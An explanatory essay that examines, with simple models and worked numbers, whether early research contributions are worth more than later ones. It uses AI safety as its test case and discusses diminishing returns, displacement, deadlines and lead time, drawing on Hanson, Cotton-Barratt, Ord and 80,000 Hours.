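# Whether early contributions to a research field are worth more than later ones, with AI safety as the test case

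## What exactly is claimed about early contributions?

A common argument holds that the first contributions to a young research field are worth much more than later ones. When nobody has written seriously about some danger, the first serious book on it gets readers to consider the danger for the first time, and a few of them start to work on it. Once ninety-nine such books exist, nearly everyone a book could reach has already met the subject, so the hundredth changes little. The first book therefore does far more good than the hundredth, even if the two are equal in quality (the hundredth may well be better, since its author could read the other ninety-nine).

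AI safety research tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, and in particular to keep very capable systems under human control. It is a useful test case because few people worked on it in the 2000s and many more do now. If the argument is right, those who joined early had much more effect than those who join today.

### Who makes the argument

The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Idea Talkers Clump*, a blog post defending his book *The Age of Em* (2016), that the first people to study a scenario can make the easy discoveries, and that further work gains less once many people have studied it. He had noticed the same pattern while writing the book, with "sharply diminishing returns" to continued work on it. The book describes a society in which the first broadly human-level AI consists of "ems", software emulations of particular human brains. Critics complained that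 he had studied the wrong scenario, because they expected programmers to build human-level AI from ordinary code, including machine learning. Hanson replied that their scenario gets at least a hundred times as much attention as ems, and that he very much doubted it was a hundred times as likely. He offered to bet on ems at ten to one.

Hanson later took back his inference that thinkers should spread their attention across scenarios more evenly than the probabilities. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who researches how to set priorities, had reminded him that if value grows with the logarithm of effort, the best split is proportional to probability. The case for ems still holds, because under logarithmic returns an extra hour on a scenario is worth its probability divided by the work already done on it. If one scenario has a tenth of another's probability and a hundredth of its attention, an extra hour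 on it is therefore worth ten times as much.

In *How much should we spread out across future scenarios?*, Anders Sandberg shared the intuition that early progress is quick and easy, and traced to it the habit among effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good) of looking for neglected fields. He then tested it in a small model where one unit of effort is divided among several scenarios, one scenario comes true, and the payoff is the square root of the effort spent on that one. With two scenarios of known probability, an even split gave an average payoff of about 0.71, while leaning towards the likelier scenario gave up to 0.8, the opposite of what he had expected. The even split was best when he replaced the probabilities with pure guesses. Sandberg still sided with Hanson, because forecasters know little about which future will arrive and more forecasting effort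 soon stops helping. But his model shows that diminishing returns alone are no reason to favour an obscure topic, since a first effort is worth a lot only if the topic turns out to matter.

Most people who meet the argument today probably get it from career advice. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers, says that the more effort already goes into a problem, the harder it is to make a meaningful contribution, because of diminishing returns. Its example is medicine. The United States has over 850,000 doctors, so one more adds little there, whereas health in poor countries gets so much less attention that about $5,000 can still save a life.

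These writers compare an hour or a career spent in a field with few researchers to the same time spent in a field with many. None of them compares a field's first book with its hundredth, which would be a worse comparison because one book may contain a year of work and another twenty years.

### A field with ten problems

Suppose a field has ten problems, and each takes one researcher one year to solve. Solving the most valuable problem is worth 10 points, the next 9, and so on down to 1. Ada works in the first year, a second researcher takes over in the next, and so on for ten years. Each researcher picks the most valuable problem still open.

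The *marginal value* of work is the value that one more unit of it adds, given all the other work. After nine years the field's total value is 54 points, and a tenth year adds 1. The *average value* is the total divided by the number of years, which is 6 points. Someone who judged the field by its average at that point would expect a tenth year of work to add six times as much as it does.

Work has *diminishing returns* when each further unit adds less than the one before. On a graph of total value against total work, the curve flattens, and Feng, writing for effective altruists, identifies marginal value with its slope. Feng explains that this assumes people are rational and use up the most productive opportunities first. If the ten researchers picked their problems at random, each year would add 5.5 points on average and returns would not diminish. Returns also don't diminish if the ten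 problems are steps to a single breakthrough that is worth nothing until somebody completes the last one. *against neglectedness* points out that someone then has to get through the hard part regardless, so every hour along the way counts equally.

So far this is all about the field. What about Ada? Her *direct output*, meaning what she produced whether or not someone else would have produced it, is 10 points, against 1 for the last researcher. Her *counterfactual value* is the difference between the world with her contribution and the world that would have existed without it, and that number is much harder to get. If Ada had stayed away and nobody had filled her year, the second researcher would have started with the 10-point problem, everyone after would have moved up one place, and after ten years the field would have lacked only the problem worth 1. On that reckoning Ada added 1 point,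 exactly as much as the last researcher did. (The reckoning leaves out the time during which the world had her solution and would otherwise have been waiting for it, and it assumes that her work drew nobody else in.)

Cotton-Barratt made a related distinction in a post for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He wrote that the average value of research would be the right figure if research left undone now could never be done later. In practice somebody will probably do it later, so an estimate has to be based on how much further along the extra work now would put the field at each future date.

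This disagreement has also come up about AI safety itself. In 2014 the philosopher Toby Ord published an essay with the Global Priorities Project on when to work on reducing existential risks, the risks of human extinction or some equally permanent disaster. A reader commented that if AI safety was growing, a person who worked sooner would do "a larger fraction of the total". Another replied that whoever takes the easy problems leaves fewer for others, so the two effects should cancel. The first commenter was counting direct output and the second counterfactual value, so each could be right about the quantity they had in mind. Much of the wider argument about early contributors is also between people counting different quantities.

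### Four meanings of "early"

A contribution can be early by the calendar, early in publication rank (its place in the order of publication within its field or subfield), early relative to when anyone needs the result, or early in the sense that few others are working on the subject. Pioneers are popularly pictured as early in all four ways, so it is easy to miss how often a contribution is early in only some of them.

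*The Age of Em* shows that a work can come late in a topic's history and still be one of the first substantial contributions to it. Sandberg noted in a review that the idea of copying a mind into a computer was already old when Hanson's book appeared, but he judged the book the first thorough treatment of what such copies would mean for a society.

Rank also differs from the number of people at work. If twenty laboratories race to the same result and one publishes a week ahead, its paper ranks first in a crowded field, but without it the result would have come only a week later. By contrast, an ancient historian who replied to Hanson in *Why Does Research Clump?* described topics that receive a serious contribution every twenty years or so, by which time whoever wrote the last important article has probably forgotten the details and whoever wrote the one before has retired. A new article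 on such a topic may come centuries after its study began, with hardly anybody else working on it.

The first paper on a virus that is already spreading is early in its field but not early relative to the need for it. Hanson gave an example of work done far ahead of the need when the research group AI Impacts interviewed him in September 2019 for *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He imagined asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war or social media addiction. They would have been the first in the field, with no competitors and nearly a thousand years to prepare, but nothing they wrote would have helped.

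That interview is consistent with his defence of *The Age of Em*, because "early" can mean either that few people work on a subject or that the need for the work is far off. In the blog post he used the first sense and praised first efforts on neglected scenarios. In the interview he used the second and said it was probably the wrong time to put much effort into AI risk, because people would know more later and resources saved now would have grown. His advice to wait depends heavily on his view at the time that human-level AI was at least a century away. Even so, he wanted somebody working on the problem at all times, because only people who think about a subject can tell when its time has come. He said a dozen might do, or perhaps a hundred if their work also advanced other areas of theory. He was therefore making a version of the claim about early contributions, since he thought the first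 dozen people mattered a good deal and the next thousand should wait.

If we consider only distance from need, then, we should presume that early work is worth less. Ord reached the same conclusion from what he called nearsightedness, meaning that the further off a need is, the less we know about which work will be useful. He did think that some kinds of work gain from an early start.

Diminishing returns support the claim when "early" means that little work exists and few others are about to do more. Publication rank is a rough proxy for this, and calendar date is a rougher one. Even a good count of the people and money in a field is not enough, because, as Caspar Oesterheld (2020) argues, it is difficult to translate the resources already invested into the value of the next contribution. Whether the count seems large also depends on the comparison group. Hanson observed in the AI Impacts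 interview that serious researchers on AI risk were a tiny share of the world's people, but that those who thought about AI risk were a huge share of the people willing to think seriously about the future. He called the field too crowded based on the second share.

Working in an empty field also has disadvantages. *Why Does Research Clump?* argues that most people cannot see the weak points in their own ideas, and that a community whose members criticise one another is much more likely to make progress. Someone who writes on a subject that few people care about may wait years for a competent objection. Hanson had allowed that a topic may need a minimum number of researchers before any of them gets far, but he saw little evidence of this in his own case. If a field does have such a minimum, its most valuable contribution could be the fifth or the twentieth.

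### Four meanings of "impact"

"Impact" is nearly as ambiguous. It may mean citations (the number of later papers that refer to a work), credit (the reputation the author gains), influence on what later researchers do, or the good the work does in the world.

Citations are the easiest to count, and Hanson used them in the interview as one of the most concrete measures of how much a single idea contributes. But a scholar may cite the customary first paper on a topic without having learned anything from it. Credit depends heavily on luck. In Sandberg's model, a forecaster who stakes nearly everything on one scenario is usually wrong, but occasionally the future they analysed in great detail arrives and they win intense praise. Hanson suspected that credit steers research away from usefulness more generally, since academics favour topics that let them impress one another.

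Influence on later work is closer to what the argument is about, but it can still mislead as a measure of worth. Hanson said that people worried about AI risk had pushed decision theory, the study of rational choice, in directions that others had neglected. He valued this for its own sake, "not because it's good for AI". He also feared that so much public alarm, so long before the problem became acute, would lead people to dismiss such warnings as scaremongering by the time it did. If he was right, some of the early writers' great influence was harmful.

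The claim is that early contributions do more good than later ones. In AI safety, a contribution does good if it makes a catastrophe caused by AI less likely or less damaging than it would have been without the contribution. Citations, credit and influence can be evidence of this effect, but a first paper could have more of all three even if it only brought forward by a month something that others were about to publish.

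Suppose two pieces of work are of equal quality and take the same number of hours, but one is done while the field has few results and few workers, and the other when it has many. The claim is that the earlier one adds more to the good eventually done, when each is measured against the world without it. "More" could mean twice or a thousand times, and people who repeat the argument seldom give a figure. The comparison also has to cover first efforts in general, including those that were forgotten. We pick out the first *serious* book on a subject in hindsight, after it has found its readers, and that choice already favours the early author.

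### Why a newcomer or a funder should care

80,000 Hours lists power-seeking AI systems first among the core problems on its website, but it also warns readers against working on crowded problems. Both can be good advice, since a big enough problem can be worth joining late, but following both requires knowing how steeply the value of an additional researcher falls. If it falls steeply, a newcomer does better to look for a neglected question within AI safety or work on another danger altogether, and a foundation should prefer the first grant on an unstudied question to another grant on a popular one. If early researchers stood out mainly in direct output, because others would soon have solved the same problems, a newcomer has missed less than the argument for early contributions suggests.

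Even if a year of AI safety work in 2005 was worth a hundred years of work today, a graduate deciding what to work on now can't choose to have started then. She has to compare the present marginal value of a year in AI safety with that of a year spent on something else open to her.

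## Why would each further piece of research be worth less?

Ada's field had diminishing returns because its researchers knew which problem was worth most and always worked on that one next. Real researchers can rarely rank problems this well, but returns can diminish even when nobody can rank them at all. They can diminish even when there is only one problem, as long as nobody knows how much work it will take.

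### One problem of unknown difficulty

Cotton-Barratt began with problems such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a concrete description of human values. We know that both are hard, but not how hard, even to within a factor of ten. Giving every child a laptop is also hard, but a planner could work out roughly what it would cost. In his model, each problem takes a fixed total amount of work to solve, and that work brings no benefit until the problem is solved.

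Someone who doesn't know the difficulty can still have beliefs about it. Cotton-Barratt's rough test for deep ignorance is that the person gives no tenfold range of difficulty more than a 30% chance of containing the answer. The simplest belief of this kind gives every tenfold range between a lower limit a and an upper limit b the same probability. On a logarithmic scale the whole range has length ln(b/a), where ln is the natural logarithm, and x units of work cover a length of ln(x/a). The chance that the field has solved the problem by the time total work reaches x is the share covered:

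chance of success by x = ln(x/a) / ln(b/a)

The slope of this curve is the extra chance that one more unit of work brings:

marginal chance at x = 1 / (x × ln(b/a))

Suppose we think a problem will take between 1 and 10,000 researcher-years to solve, and we spread the probability evenly on a log scale, so each of the four powers of ten in that range gets 25%. After n researcher-years, the next one adds about 1/(9.2n) to the chance of success, where 9.2 is approximately ln(10,000). That is about 1.1 percentage points after 10 researcher-years and 0.011 after 1,000. Every doubling of total work adds the same 7.5 percentage points, but going from 10 to 20 takes 10 researcher-years, while going from 1,000 to 2,000 takes 1,000.

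In this example, a year of early work has a better chance of solving the problem than a year of later work, because the problem might turn out to be easy, and if it is, the first few years will be enough. Researchers aren't taking the easy problems first, since there is only one problem.

Those figures are estimates made before anyone starts work. After 1,000 researcher-years, there is a 75% chance that the field has already solved the problem, in which case another year adds nothing. A newcomer who sees that the problem is still open can rule that out, and Cotton-Barratt's formula for the chance that her year solves it is 1/(x × ln(b/x)). This gives 1.4% after 10 researcher-years and 0.043% after 1,000, so the value of her year still falls between those two points, but by a factor of 33 instead of 100.

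The guess about the upper limit has little effect on the estimate. If the problem might take up to a million researcher-years instead of 10,000, the newcomer's chance after 10 years of work drops only from 1.4% to 0.9%, because the formula uses the logarithm of b. Cotton-Barratt concluded that a guess about a problem's difficulty will seldom change an estimate by more than a factor of ten or so, whereas differences in the amount of past work affect it in full. He made exceptions for problems that are probably impossible, such as building a perpetual motion machine, and for those certainly far from a solution, such as sending people to other stars.

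He offered the even spread only as a crude approximation. He also considered a Pareto distribution, which Fallenstein and Mennen had proposed for the difficulty of building general-purpose AI. This distribution has no upper limit. If a problem is still unsolved after x units of work, one more unit has a chance of α/x of solving it, where α is a constant, so the newcomer's chance does fall by the full factor of 100. When the argument was posted on the forum LessWrong as *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, a reader asked why we should expect difficulties to follow a Pareto distribution. The question is fair, because both distributions are based on assumptions about how to represent ignorance rather than on records of solved problems.

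The model also treats all work as interchangeable, although researchers follow particular approaches, some of which are dead ends. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) analyses a solver whose problem is either easy or hard and who can keep inventing approaches, each either valid or flawed. When an approach hasn't worked so far, the solver can't tell whether the approach is flawed or the problem is hard. A solver who knew the difficulty would never return to an abandoned approach, but one who doesn't know it should alternate between new approaches and old ones, because repeated failure suggests that the problem is hard and that the old approaches deserved more time. An idea that seemed fruitless when a field was young can therefore later turn out to work.

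### A field of many problems

In *Part 4* of the same series, Cotton-Barratt (2015) extended the argument from single problems to whole fields. He proposed a "law of logarithmic returns", which he meant as a good first approximation rather than an exact law. If returns are logarithmic, every doubling of total work adds the same benefit, so the value of each further unit of work is inversely proportional to the total already done.

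The derivation assumes that the difficulties of the problems vary smoothly over several orders of magnitude, that a problem's benefit is not strongly related to its difficulty, and that no single discovery is worth far more than the next most valuable one.

Suppose a field has forty equally valuable problems, of which ten take 1 researcher-year each, ten take 10, ten take 100 and ten take 1,000. Researchers who start with the easiest will solve the first ten in 10 researcher-years, the next ten in 100 and the ten after that in 1,000. Returns are logarithmic, meaning that each tenfold increase in total work brings roughly the same number of solutions. The decline is steeper than in Ada's field, where every problem took a year and only the values differed. Her year was worth 10 points and her successor's was worth 9, whereas under logarithmic returns a unit of work is worth half as much once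 total work has doubled.

Researchers would take the easiest problem first if they could judge difficulty but not benefit. If they could judge both, they would start with the problem with the most benefit per unit of work. Cotton-Barratt argues that returns are still roughly logarithmic in that case, because the ratios of benefit to work also cover several orders of magnitude, provided that benefits vary less than difficulties do. If researchers could judge neither, they might as well work on everything in parallel. The easiest problems would still be solved first, but much of the early effort would go into hard problems that take far longer to solve. Real researchers have partial knowledge, so he expects real fields to lie between these extremes.

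To see how far parallel work departs from the logarithmic rule, he set up a spreadsheet with 100 problems of equal benefit. The first takes 1 unit of work, and each later one takes 5% more than the one before. The hardest takes about 125 units, and all of them together take about 2,610. (His post gives the total as 2,484, which is the sum of the first 99.) With parallel work, the field has solved 16 problems after 200 units and 58 after 1,000. Between those two points, the marginal return falls to about a quarter of its earlier value, compared with a fifth under the logarithmic rule.

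The gap widens later on. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units, the marginal return falls by a factor of only 1.4, where the rule predicts 2, because all the effort goes into the few problems that remain. When he extended the list to 200 problems, the factor was 1.9. So the rule works quite well in the middle of a long list but becomes inaccurate when a short list is nearly finished.

If a field's total work doubles every three years and returns are logarithmic, the field would make the same amount of progress in every three-year period, and the public would see steady advances. But the value of a researcher-year would halve every three years, so someone who joined after twelve years would add a sixteenth as much per year as someone who was there at the start.

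This reasoning depends heavily on a problem's benefit being unrelated to its difficulty. If problems that take 100 researcher-years are worth ten times as much as those that take 10, every researcher-year is worth the same and returns don't diminish. If the easiest problems are also the most valuable, as Cotton-Barratt says they sometimes are, the value of further research falls faster than the rule predicts.

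Economists have also used a much gentler decline. *Research Cycles* (Bramoullé and Saint-Paul 2006) models how researchers divide their time between existing fields and new ones. It gives each paper an intrinsic value of ω − β(ln n − ln n̄), where ω is the field's potential, n is the number of papers already in it, n̄ is the number with which a new field starts, and β sets how fast returns diminish. The logarithm applies to the value of a single paper, not to the field's total, so every doubling of the number of papers lowers the value of the next one by the same amount. In a field that starts with one paper and has a potential of 10 points, with β equal to 1, a paper written when there are already 100 is worth 5.4 points. Under logarithmic returns, the value would have fallen from 10 points to 0.1. Bramoullé and Saint-Paul assume their formula rather than derive it, so it is no evidence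 that real fields decline this slowly. But someone who says that research has diminishing returns, or even that a logarithm describes them, could mean that the hundredth paper is worth about half as much as the first or a hundredth as much.

### The first years of a field

The logarithmic rule is least reliable for the very first work in a field, which is the work the claim is about. Cotton-Barratt warned that the rule's justification breaks down at the beginning and the end of a field. If marginal value is proportional to 1 divided by total work, it grows without limit as total work approaches zero. This implies, absurdly, that the first minute anyone spends on a subject is worth more than any number of later careers.

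His list of 100 problems gives more sensible answers, though they vary a good deal with how researchers choose what to work on. If they take the easiest problem first, the first unit of work solves one problem. After 100 units, the next problem takes about 6, so a unit of work is worth a sixth of what it was at the start, rather than a hundredth. The decline is slow at first because many problems are nearly as easy as the easiest. If researchers work on all 100 in parallel, the first 99 units solve nothing, the hundredth solves the first problem, and after that a solution arrives about every five units.

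Some historical evidence suggests that the decline is slower at the start. *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* (Wagner-Döbler, 2001) found that a square-root law fitted the early phases of nineteenth-century mathematics and physics better than a logarithmic one. Under a square-root law, a further unit of work is worth a tenth as much once total work has grown a hundredfold.

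Returns can also rise before they fall. In *A cause can be too neglected* (2020), the animal welfare writer saulius describes looking into the treatment of baitfish and of rodents fed to pet snakes. He at first counted it as an advantage that almost nobody worked on either, but came to see it as a disadvantage too. The first people on a subject have no earlier knowledge to build on, every employee of a new organisation is a beginner, and funders have never heard of the problem. Commenters suggested that the usual formulas should already allow for this by scoring such causes as hard to make progress on. saulius agreed in principle, but pointed out that the formulas can't be applied to a brand-new cause, because any contribution to it is an infinite percentage increase in resources.

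Some of the early work in a field has to be done only once, such as defining the terms that later papers use and building the first instruments or collecting the first data. A larger group of researchers can also achieve more per person, because its members can criticise one another's ideas and specialise. Ben Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, argued that the fifth employee of a small charity can easily add more than the fourth, because a larger staff can specialise more. *Concave and convex altruism* compares such cases to a gold deposit deep underground. Most of the early effort goes into digging, then the miners take out the gold that is easiest to reach, and after that each further ounce takes more effort. A graph of total gold against total effort is therefore S-shaped.

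Suppose a field's progress after x researcher-years, as a share of everything it could achieve, is x²/(x² + 100). The first year adds 1% of the total, the sixth 6.5% and the hundredth 0.02%. The first year is worth about fifty times as much as the hundredth, which fits the claim that earlier work is worth more, but the sixth is worth more than six times as much as the first. These figures count only the progress each year adds immediately. The first year's groundwork may be what makes the sixth so productive, and its eventual value depends on whether anybody builds on it.

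It can be hard to tell which part of such a curve a field is on. In a podcast that saulius quoted, the philosopher Will MacAskill gave AI as an example of an S-curve. He said that if nobody had ever discussed the dangers of AI and people suddenly noticed them, they would not know what to do. He thought that by 2020 his community had already done the work of getting started, which was a reason to continue with AI instead of moving to a new subject. A year later another commenter placed AI research at the far left of the curve, because nobody was yet building anything like a dangerous AI and research papers only informed more research papers. Both had the same curve in mind, but they disagreed about whether the next researcher would be worth more than the last.

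Studies of how research output changes with an institution's size don't settle whether each further piece of research in a field is worth less. AI Impacts' *Returns to scale in research* (2016) found a mixture of increasing, constant and decreasing returns for universities and mostly increasing returns for nations, but a university of any size can work in an old field or a new one.

### When one discovery outweighs the rest

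Cotton-Barratt left out fields in which one discovery is worth far more than any other, because total value in such a field jumps when somebody makes that discovery and barely changes at other times. Benefits in these fields are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that a few discoveries account for much of the total. AI safety may be such a field, if most of its value would come from a single dependable way to keep very capable systems under control.

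Suppose a field has 100 problems that each take a year to solve. Ninety-nine are worth 1 point each and one is worth 1,000, or 91% of the total. If researchers can recognise the important problem, they solve it first, and the first year is worth a thousand times any other. If they can't, and take the problems in random order, each year has the same one-in-a-hundred chance of solving it. Each year's expected value is then about 11 points, so expected returns don't diminish.

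So heavy tails can make the claim about early contributions much stronger or remove its basis, depending on how well the first researchers can tell which problems matter most. They usually know the least about the field, so it is doubtful that they can pick out its most important problem. But that problem may also be one of the easier ones. For a field where one discovery matters most and its difficulty is unknown, Cotton-Barratt recommended going back to the model of a single problem, in which a year of early work has a better chance of success than a year of later work, even if nobody can identify the important problem in advance.

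Heavy tails also make the average first contribution worth much more than the typical one. In the random-order example, the first year's work is nearly always worth 1 point, but it averages 11 because in rare cases it is worth 1,000. A historian who read a few first papers would probably find that they achieved very little, and could wrongly conclude that first papers aren't worth writing.

### When answers raise new questions

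The argument so far assumes that every field has a fixed list of problems, which researchers gradually use up. Cotton-Barratt doubted this, because he thought that more work in a field usually raises the number of questions under study. He suggested one possible exception, the classification of finite simple groups, a project to list all the basic building blocks of one kind of mathematical structure. He used this doubt to defend the logarithmic rule. Returns to parallel work departed from the rule because the list ran out, so if lists don't run out, the departure is mostly an artefact of assuming a fixed list.

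Even when researchers solve the easiest problems first, returns keep diminishing only if the new problems they uncover are on the whole harder or less valuable than the ones they solve. That may well be common. But if every solution reveals a new problem that is just as easy and just as valuable, the thousandth researcher-year is worth as much as the first. A new method can even make old problems easier, so that one that would have taken 100 researcher-years takes 5.

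When a field does run low, its researchers can start another. In Bramoullé and Saint-Paul's model, founding a field takes more labour than adding to an existing one, and nobody knows the new field's potential, which may be zero, until somebody has written its first paper. If we ignore the reputation that authors gain from citations, researchers stay in existing fields as long as the next paper there is worth more than the same time spent founding a new field. Once the two are equal, researchers begin to found new fields, and from then on an hour on the first paper of a new field is worth the same on average as an hour on the latest paper of an old one.

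If real researchers chose that well, a newcomer would gain nothing by looking for an empty field, since people would already be working in the good ones. The advice to look for neglected subjects assumes that researchers overlook some good fields, or that they choose subjects for reasons other than the good their work would do. In the model, they choose subjects to win the esteem of other scientists.

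## Does going first add anything if others would have done the same work?

If returns diminish steeply, the first year of work in a field achieves far more than the thousandth. But one commenter on Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) objected that when early workers take the easy problems, later workers achieve less because only harder ones are left. Under certain assumptions, this loss exactly cancels the early workers' gain.

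### Why the two effects can cancel

Suppose a field has to be ready by a fixed deadline, and only the total amount of work finished by then matters. Let V(N) be the value of N units of work. If other people will do N units before the deadline whatever happens, one more unit brings the total to N + 1 and adds

V(N + 1) − V(N)

This expression does not include the date, so a unit of work adds the same amount on the first day as on the last.

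A worker's direct output can be much larger than her counterfactual value. Suppose V = ln(1 + x), where x is total work, and others will do 1,000 units. (The numbers here, and in later examples that name no source, are illustrations, not estimates for any real field.) The first worker takes the total from 0 to 1, so her direct output is ln 2, or 0.69. Without her, the field would have ended at ln 1,001 instead of ln 1,002, so her counterfactual value is only 0.001. For whoever does the last unit, direct output and counterfactual value are both 0.001.

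The missing 0.69 is the amount by which the first worker reduces what everyone else adds. Because of the first worker, the second adds 0.41 instead of 0.69, the third adds 0.29 instead of 0.41, and so on through the thousandth. This effect is called *displacement*. When someone solves a problem, the people who would have solved it move on to the next one, which is usually harder or less valuable.

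The calculation also treats a unit of work as equally productive at every date. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) drops that assumption in a formal model of when to start a fixed-length pause in AI development, during which researchers do extra safety work. Delaying the pause is better only if more capable AI systems make the research more productive and knowledge gained early would have faded. When both are true, a late unit of work can be worth more than an early one, so dropping the assumption doesn't necessarily favor whoever goes first.

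### Displacement when researchers compete

In the example, displacement doesn't harm the field, because the others move on, but competition can make it harmful. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) models a fixed number of researchers who choose among open problems and pay a cost to switch when somebody solves the one they are working on.

Their simplest case has two researchers and two problems. Suppose the problems are worth 16 and 10 points, a lone researcher has a 50% chance of solving either, and two researchers on the same problem have a 75% chance between them. They can expect 8 + 5 = 13 points in total if they split up, but only 12 if both work on the 16-point problem. Both choose that problem anyway, because each expects half of the 12 points, and 6 is more than the 5 she could expect from working on the other problem alone. The researcher who joins her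 colleague adds 4 points to the expected total but collects 6, taking the other 2 from her colleague's expected reward.

The loss grows over several periods. A planner would be in less of a hurry to solve a good problem, because one left alone this year will still be there next year. Competing researchers get no reward for waiting, so they tackle good problems too soon. In the model's equilibrium, the total value of research falls to what it would be if everyone worked on the least valuable problem that anyone solves.

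This happens even though Hopenhayn and Squintani assume that researchers receive the full social value of their solutions. Stronger patents would not help, because patents give rights to solutions, not to open problems. Their result is theoretical, and they had mainly commercial research in mind. Still, it suggests that being first to solve a problem everyone wants to solve is a poor way to add counterfactual value, even if it pays well.

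### When nobody knows the deadline

The commenter on Ord's article who had argued for starting sooner gave an example in which AI risk might arrive in 10 years or in 50, and most of the research might happen more than 20 years from now. If the risk arrives in 10 years, the later researchers will be too late to solve the easy problems, so they can't make the early work redundant. The person who replied said they didn't quite understand the example, and the objection about easy problems doesn't answer it.

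Suppose there is a 10% chance that the need comes when others have done 10 units of work, and a 90% chance that it comes when they have done 1,000. An extra unit finished before the earlier date counts in both cases, so its expected value is

0.1 × ln(12/11) + 0.9 × ln(1,002/1,001) ≈ 0.0087 + 0.0009 = 0.0096

A unit of work done after the earlier date helps only if the need comes late, so its expected value today is 0.0009. The early unit is worth about eleven times as much, and nine-tenths of its value comes from the unlikely case that the need comes early. Even if the chance of an early need were only 1%, the early unit would be worth nearly twice as much as the late one.

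Cotton-Barratt (2015) made this argument about existential risks in general in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. Many people will be able to work on risks that come late, he wrote, but "only we are in a position to mitigate early risks".

Everyone who finishes before the earlier date has the advantage. The first of them adds no more than the tenth, because each raises the total at that date by one unit. An uncertain deadline is therefore a reason to work soon, but it does not make the first publication in a field especially valuable.

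Ord's main reason for delay only slightly weakens the argument for early work. He thought it quite plausible that specific research on a distant risk is worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, partly because it may address the wrong problem. In the example, most of an early unit's value comes from the case where the need is close, when researchers can see fairly well what will help. If we cut the early unit's value to a tenth only in the case where the need comes late, it is still worth 0.0088, nearly ten times as much as a late unit.

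A more serious difficulty is that the work possible before an early deadline may be too little to achieve anything. Assuming logarithmic returns rules this out. If the field needs 500 units of groundwork before any result is useful, an eleventh unit adds nothing when the deadline is early.

Cook and Corlouer (2022) allow for this in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. They model a single funder who knows how likely artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level AI) is to arrive by any given date, but not when it will arrive. Each year the funder divides its money between research, influence over AI developers, and savings that earn interest. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve as the field becomes better prepared. If safety is hard and the median arrival date is 2030, the funder should spend about 35% of its capital a year during the 2020s. If the median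 is 2050, that falls to about 5% to 7%. Cook and Corlouer estimated that real funders were spending at most 3%.

In a few cases in Cook and Corlouer's model, it is better to save for a late arrival even when an early one is more likely, because the money could not prepare the field well enough in time. Most of their results support spending sooner, but those results depend on guesses about diminishing returns and the difficulty of the problem. Cook and Corlouer also list their poor modelling of research by others as a critical limitation. This seriously weakens the model as a reply to the displacement objection, which is about how much others will do.

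### When people use results as they arrive

The cancellation also fails when a result is useful as soon as somebody finds it. Every year in which the field is further ahead then counts, not just the total on a single date.

Suppose a field produces a benefit of ln x per year once total work has reached x, and total work grows at a constant rate g. An extra unit at time s raises the benefit at each later time t by about 1/x(t) per year. Because x(t) = x(s)e^(g(t−s)), the extra benefit shrinks as the field grows, and adding it up over all later years gives

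∫ₛ^∞ dt / x(t) = 1 / (g × x(s))

If total work doubles every three years, g is about 0.23. A unit of work is then worth 0.43 when the total is 10. Twenty years later, when the total is about 1,000, a unit is worth 0.0043, a hundredth as much. In this case, the claim that early contributions are worth more holds fully for counterfactual value.

Others still catch up. Half of the extra benefit arrives within the first three years, and after twenty years the field looks almost the same as it would have without the early worker. She contributed *lead time*, meaning how much sooner results arrived because of her work. One person can give a small field a long lead. An extra unit of work puts the field in this example about five months ahead when it does 2.3 units a year, but only a day and a half ahead when it does 230.

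Cotton-Barratt had earlier worked out a similar result for a single problem of unknown difficulty. If a field would have found the solution in a year when it spent R dollars, an extra dollar brings the solution forward by 1/R of a year. He applied this to fusion power, with annual spending of $5 billion, an annual benefit of $1,000 billion, and an even chance of success by the time total spending has grown a hundredfold.

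At that rate of spending, an extra $1 million would bring fusion forward by about an hour and three-quarters, which is worth $200 million. That figure is too high, because the research may fail and because each dollar brings fusion forward by less once annual spending has grown. Allowing for both, Cotton-Barratt estimated $22 of benefit for each extra dollar. If the world spent $50 billion a year on fusion and his other inputs stayed the same, the estimate would be $2.20.

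He also counted displacement as a benefit, because an early contributor who helps solve a problem frees the money others would have spent on it for other uses. He suggested that a freed dollar might be worth 80 cents if others would spend it less well than the contributor could. He expected this to change the answer by at most a factor of two in most cases, and to matter least for problems whose solution is far off.

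Some AI safety research is of this kind. A technique that makes an existing chatbot less likely to help with a crime is useful as soon as a company adopts it. A technique for controlling a system that nobody can build yet has no such immediate use, so the deadline calculation is the better guide for that kind of work.

### When others would not have done it

So far, other people were certain to do their share. That is a strong assumption for a field that hardly exists yet.

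The same assumption has misled people choosing jobs. Early on, 80,000 Hours used the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If she had not taken the job, somebody else probably would have, so she makes less difference than her operations suggest. The organisation sometimes went further, suggesting that a worker's direct impact is typically close to zero after accounting for the person who would have replaced them. It withdrew that claim in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) and apologised to readers it might have discouraged from taking valuable jobs.

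According to the article, an employer may find no one else for a job, or only someone noticeably worse. The person who would otherwise have got the job can also do good elsewhere. Nobody knows in general how large these effects are, but even if half of a large direct impact would have happened anyway, the other half is still large.

80,000 Hours was writing about jobs that an employer wants to fill. Nobody advertises for someone to write the first paper on an unrecognised danger, so a replacement is even less certain. In the fixed-deadline example, suppose there is a 1% chance that nobody else would ever have entered the field. The first worker's expected counterfactual value is then about 0.01 × 0.69 + 0.99 × 0.001, or 0.008, eight times what it was when the others were certain to come. This increase doesn't apply to someone who arrives after 1,000 others, because she can see that they came.

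Uncertainty about how much work others will do also matters, even if they will certainly do some. Under logarithmic returns, an extra unit of work is worth about 1 divided by the total, and Cotton-Barratt pointed out that its expected value is the average of that fraction, not 1 divided by the average total. If the total is equally likely to be 10 or 1,000 units, an extra unit is worth about 0.05 on average. Someone who used the average total of 505 would get about 0.002 and greatly undervalue the work.

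A researcher who joins a field of thousands can also have a counterfactual value close to her direct output, if she takes up a question that none of the others would have touched. And some pioneers did work that others would have done without them. One way a decade of early AI safety work might go to waste, according to Ord, is that mainstream AI researchers were going to do it anyway. Deciding whether they were requires evidence, in each case, about what those researchers were already doing.

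### "AI soon" and "AI later"

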